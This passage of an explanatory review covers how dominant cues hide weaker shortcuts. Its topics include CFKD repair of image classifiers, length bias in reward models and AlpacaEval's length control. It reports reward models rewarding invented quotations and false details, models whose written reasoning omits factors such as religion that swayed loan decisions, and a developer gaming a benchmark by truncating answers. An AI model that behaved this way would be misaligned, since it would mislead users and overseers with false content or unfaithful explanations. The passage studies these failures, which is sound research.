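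CFKD measures progress by feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true. True counterfactuals are trivial explanations, so a successful repair makes explanations more trivial, whereas DiVE's oracle test scores non-trivial explanations higher. The two goals are compatible because a developer wants to find a model's shortcut first and then remove it.

Three rounds of 100 counterfactuals each were enough to make the follicle explanations alter the cell layers instead of the size. This is encouraging, but Bender, Anders and colleagues had no unbiased follicle test data at that point and could only inspect the pictures.

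### How well CFKD repairs a classifier

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, switched to SCE, the explanation method with a lock, and tested how much each part matters. On the Square dataset, a person, an oracle, and a program that knew where the square was all worked as teachers. With a teacher that answered at random, the model did no better than guessing, so extra pictures alone don't explain the benefit.

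The explanation method mattered just as much. The table gives the average accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of class and shortcut.

| Dataset | Before repair | With ACE | With DiME | With FastDiME | With SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Smiling with copyright tag | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

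The teacher can't correct a shortcut that the explanations don't show. On Square, for example, ACE rarely changed the background, and retraining on its counterfactuals did not help.

Delzer and Bender (2026) compare CFKD with four other repairs. In every setting, the best of those four was either deep feature reweighting (DFR) or RR-ClArC. DFR, from Kirichenko and colleagues, retrains the network's last layer on balanced data. RR-ClArC estimates the direction of a known shortcut in the network's features and penalises the score for changing along it. The "symmetric" settings tie the shortcut to both classes, and the "asymmetric" ones tie it to only one. The figures are again average accuracies over the four groups.

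| Setting | Unrepaired | Best other repair | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 79.6% (RR-ClArC) | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 92.4% (RR-ClArC) | 91.5% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 68.7% (RR-ClArC) | 79.6% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 80.5% (RR-ClArC) | 86.6% |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | 74.5% (RR-ClArC) | 79.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | 78.6% (RR-ClArC) | 87.2% |
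| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 81.3% (RR-ClArC) | 78.7% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8% (DFR) | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% (DFR) | 83.9% |

CFKD ranks first in six of the nine settings and second in two. On asymmetric Camelyon17, it brought no improvement on average, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Its lead on Follicles is weak evidence because the test set has only about 150 images.

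The work Delzer and Bender call a reproducibility study isn't independent of the 2025 paper. Both also worked on that paper, and CFKD's figures for the four symmetric settings and Follicles are identical in the two. The only new results for CFKD come from the four asymmetric settings, where it came first in two, second in one, and failed in one.

The comparison also gives the methods different kinds of help. The other repairs received correct labels for the shortcut, which CFKD doesn't need. CFKD received an oracle trained on data without the shortcut, which a developer with a biased dataset wouldn't have. As Bender, Anders and colleagues conceded in 2023, anyone who had such data should just train the model on it. A person could replace the oracle but would have to make about 4,000 judgements, because Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each of about 1,000 pictures. DFR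 was also at a disadvantage, since in most settings it had only 32 pictures to learn from.

On the symmetric smile task, CFKD raised accuracy on the worst group from 7.3% to 51.2%, but the repaired classifier still got about half of those faces wrong.

### When the retrained model differs from the original

After CFKD, the explanations in the 2025 paper changed the facial expression instead of the copyright tag, and the hair colour instead of make-up. The target attribute had become the dominant feature. An ordinary search then returns trivial explanations again, and any weaker shortcut that remains is as hard to see as the lipstick was at the start. SCE's lock or a margin test can help to find it.

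In Alavi's linear model, the remaining shortcuts cause no errors once the core feature outweighs all of them combined. Real smiles vary in strength, though, so lipstick could still determine the model's answer when a smile is faint.

Retraining can also lower accuracy on familiar data. When the core feature is imperfect, shortcuts can help the model classify pictures that it would get wrong from the core feature alone. In the test with cats and dogs, some groups that should have been unaffected lost 8.5 points on average, mostly when PEEL covered the last shortcut.

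A more basic problem is that the retrained model is no longer the one the developer set out to explain. If a hospital wanted to know whether an X-ray classifier it had bought relies on scanner tags, a retrained copy could mislead it, because retraining might remove a bias that the original still has or add one that it never had. The work on simplicity bias makes the second possibility realistic, since a network may learn a weaker cue only after a stronger one is removed.

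To check whether the original classifier also used the second cue, the hospital can apply the newly discovered edit to that classifier and measure how far the score moves. In Alavi's measurements on Waterbirds-2S, the original models had an average salience of 4.4 for the background and 2.6 for the watermark, so they were already using the watermark before retraining.

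## Reward models and language models with one dominant cue

A strong cue can hide weaker ones in text too, and the best-known example is answer length in reward models. A reward model scores the answers of a language model, which then learns to write answers with higher scores. The reward model itself usually learns from pairs of answers in which somebody has marked the better one. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is

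P = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the function that converts a classifier's score to a probability.

The target attribute here is the quality of the answer. Length is a possible shortcut, so it resembles the watermark more than the smile. Researchers set it aside because they already know about it, not because the model was meant to detect it. But unlike a watermark, which doesn't affect whether a person smiles, extra length may improve an answer by adding information.

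### How much of the reward gain was length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, compared a language model's answers before and after training with a reward model. They grouped the answers by length in 20-token ranges, where a token is a word or part of one, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The average of these rises, weighted by group size, is the gain in reward that longer answers can't explain.

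Suppose training raises the score of short answers from 0 to 0.1 and the score of long answers from 1 to 1.1. If the share of long answers also grows from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9. Only 0.1 of that 0.7 gain, or 14%, is a gain at equal length.

| Training data | Average length, before and after | Total gain | Gain at equal length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
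| WebGPT (questions, human ratings) | 100 → 230 tokens | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack (technical questions, upvotes) | 203 → 257 tokens | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD (conversations, synthetic ratings) | 59 → 94 tokens | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

The WebGPT figure is unreliable because few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it. When Singhal and colleagues kept the trained model closer to the original, its answers averaged 120 tokens and the share rose to 15.1%, which is still small. On Stack, the answers were already near the length limit, so there was less to gain from writing more.

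They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when training used the real reward model. The judges may have favoured length themselves. But the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer still, so training on length must have changed something else.

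Balancing the reward model's WebGPT training pairs by length changed the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another change to the data reduced the correlation to 0.35 without lowering accuracy.

Those experiments used a small model from 2023, but Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found length bias in five high-quality reward models, along with sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases toward the styles of particular models and toward certain answer orders. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length, measured in characters, as one of five style biases to correct. Correcting only length could worsen errors from the other biases, as in the Whac-A-Mole effect.

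### Setting the length difference to zero

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The chatbot's score is its win rate, the average probability that the evaluator prefers its answer. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, wanted to know what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fitted a logistic regression to the evaluator's preferences:

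P(m beats b) = σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh( (len_m − len_b) / sd ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here m is the chatbot and b is the baseline. The θ terms measure their general quality, and φ measures how much length matters when the evaluator compares the two. The standard deviation of the length differences, sd, puts those differences on a common scale, and tanh limits the effect of large ones. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other, where γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x.

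After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero and average what remains:

length-controlled win rate = 100 · average of σ( θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

For example, suppose θ_m − θ_b is −0.5, φ is 1, and the instruction term is 0. If the chatbot's answers are always one standard deviation longer, the length term adds 0.76 and the win rate is 56%. Without the length term, the win rate is 38%, so the chatbot wins most comparisons only because its answers are longer.

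Controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous chatbots' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered 38 models, and the improvement fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.07). Arena voters may also favor long answers, but probably less than the automatic evaluator does. If they favored them as much, removing the effect of length should have lowered the agreement.

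The corrected score is also harder to manipulate. Without length control, asking the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. With length control, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. For an older version of GPT-4, though, the range narrowed only from 13.8 points to 12.2. The correction may be flawed, or the concise answers may really have been worse.

A length term in a regression can't distinguish padding from content. Suppose readers don't care about length, but every 100 words of useful content add 0.3 to the log-odds that they prefer an answer. If no answer is padded, the length coefficient captures the whole effect. A 100-word worked example then gets a coefficient of zero, although it helps as much as any other 100 words. Similarly, projecting out a smile direction can also remove lipstick.

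Dubois and colleagues anticipated a deliberate version of this problem. A developer could truncate a chatbot's bad answers so that the regression attributes their poor results to length. A mild penalty on the length coefficient, φ, makes the regression attribute poor results to the model's quality before length.

### Human preferences at equal length

Length control gives a better score but doesn't identify any other bias. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use a similar regression to find out what else people prefer. Their method has three steps:

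1. Represent each answer as a list of numbers, subtract one answer's list from the other's, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This network describes each pair with about four active features out of 32.
2. Have a language model describe each feature in words, and discard descriptions that don't match new examples.
3. Estimate how each feature affects people's choices while holding the difference in word count constant.

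Without the length control, features that resemble length appear among the preferences. Movva and colleagues also remove questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because correctness might dominate people's choices. This is closer to setting aside the smile, because correctness is part of what makes an answer good.

In votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 points, and headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. In another dataset, Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered the win rate by 34 points. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with the questions, so the annotators probably weren't hostile to the environment. A reward model could still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

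The length control may not remove the whole effect of length. It uses a linear term, so each extra word changes the log-odds by the same amount, whereas Dubois and colleagues assume diminishing returns. If returns do diminish, the estimated effect of a feature such as heavy formatting could include part of the length effect that the linear term misses.

These effects are correlations in human choices, and Movva and colleagues don't claim that the features cause those choices. They also tested what a reward model learns about refusals. A model trained on the LMArena votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where random guessing scores 25%. After they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a retrained model scored 46.2%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities.

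### Attributes a reward model likes and a judge dislikes

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, exclude attributes that make an answer better. For an attribute A, they create pairs of answers with and without it and compute

R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

They also ask a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answer in each pair is better. The attribute counts as a bias if R(A) is above zero but the judge prefers the version with A less than half the time. The judge has the same role as the oracle in DiVE's test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses human preferences instead of a judge. It keeps a candidate only if the reward model disagrees with those preferences and the candidate passes a counterfactual test in both directions.

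Wang and colleagues use language models to rewrite the answers and, to exclude length, tell them to keep the length, style and tone about the same. Another language model proposes attributes, and the search repeatedly varies the most promising ones.

They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on a leading benchmark for reward models. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on new questions. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. The search began with spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward, and reached extra spacing two steps later. During the search, triple spaces raised the reward by 0.41 on average, but the judge preferred them only 3% of the time. By the formula for P, a difference of 0.41 predicts a 60% chance that people prefer the badly spaced answer.

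Invented facts had a much larger effect. In the search, made-up quotations from officials raised the reward when users asked about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues then tested false details in general, which raised the reward by 2.52, equivalent to a 93% predicted preference. The judge preferred them 16% of the time.

Some of the other biases are debatable. When users wanted support for a conspiracy theory, the reward model gave higher scores to answers that suggested talking to a mental health professional if the topic was distressing. Many people would call that good advice, and the preference counts as a bias only because the judge rated the advice unfavorably.

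The size of a bias also depends on the kind of question. Putting an answer into a list raised the reward by 2.30 for how-to questions but made almost no difference (0.02) across a broad mixture of questions. *BiasReducer* (2026) likewise starts from the observation that a reward model relies on different attributes to different degrees across datasets. An average over all questions can therefore hide a strong bias, just as an average ranking of latent factors can miss that glasses decide the prediction for one man.

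### Factors that the stated reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives readers one explanation of each decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) set aside the factors the models cited in this reasoning and tested the rest. They had seven models from 2025 decide which job applicants to interview, which loans to approve and which students to admit.

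A language model first reads some of the applications, but none of the decisions, and suggests factors that might matter. The researchers drop any factor that the tested model cites in more than 30% of its ordinary responses. For each remaining factor, they edit the applications in both directions, such as by adding or removing a sentence about religion, and count how often the decision changes each way. They also drop a factor if the tested model cites it in more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

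Most of the effects were small. In the hiring task, they ranged from about 3 to 5 percentage points and favoured women and applicants with names associated with Black Americans. One model, QwQ-32B, also favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 points. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, a net difference of about 93 decisions in 2,500. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of responses, it called the same debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem in one and said good credit outweighed it in the other.

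A third of the reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the smaller ones need confirmation. The method is also a flip test, so it can miss a factor that changes only the model's confidence.

The larger problem is that a stated factor can still be unfair. The filter removed several versions of the gender and race tests for some models because their reasoning mentioned those factors. It counts even a denial as a mention, so if a model wrote that religion was "not a factor" and then decided by religion, the filter would drop religion. Yet that is arguably the most misleading explanation a model could give. Keeping a separate list of stated factors with large effects would avoid this problem, just as reporting SCE's explanations in order keeps a dominant watermark visible.

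### Editing text instead of faces

Text is easier than pictures to edit without side effects. A program can put three spaces between words and change nothing else. Even edits that need a language model usually succeed. Wang and colleagues found that their rewriters added the intended attribute more than 90% of the time for 16 of the 17 candidates. In Alavi's experiments with image generators, by contrast, most accepted edits failed to change the true type of background.

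The one exception was an attribute that called for long bullet points, which the rewriters added only 77% of the time. They had also been told to keep the answer about the same length, which conflicted with adding long bullet points.

Adding an attribute to an answer is easier than keeping everything else the same. When two of the three rewriters made the same change to the same answer, the resulting changes in reward correlated at only about 0.5, so much of the effect on any one answer depended on how the rewriter made the edit. Averaging over the three rewriters reduces this noise, but it can't remove a side effect they all share, such as a more cautious tone. The loan experiment had a similar problem, since some edits produced unlikely applicants, such as a Hindu named Miguel Garcia.

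Length is especially hard to isolate. An edit can widen a smile in a picture without changing the hair, but it can't lengthen an answer without adding content or padding. Holding length constant can also distort the measured effects of other features. If a rewriter adds a safety warning, it has to cut something else to make room. Suppose the warning adds 0.5 points of reward and the deleted sentence had added 0.8. The test would show an effect of −0.3, which suggests that the reward model penalizes warnings when it actually rewards them.
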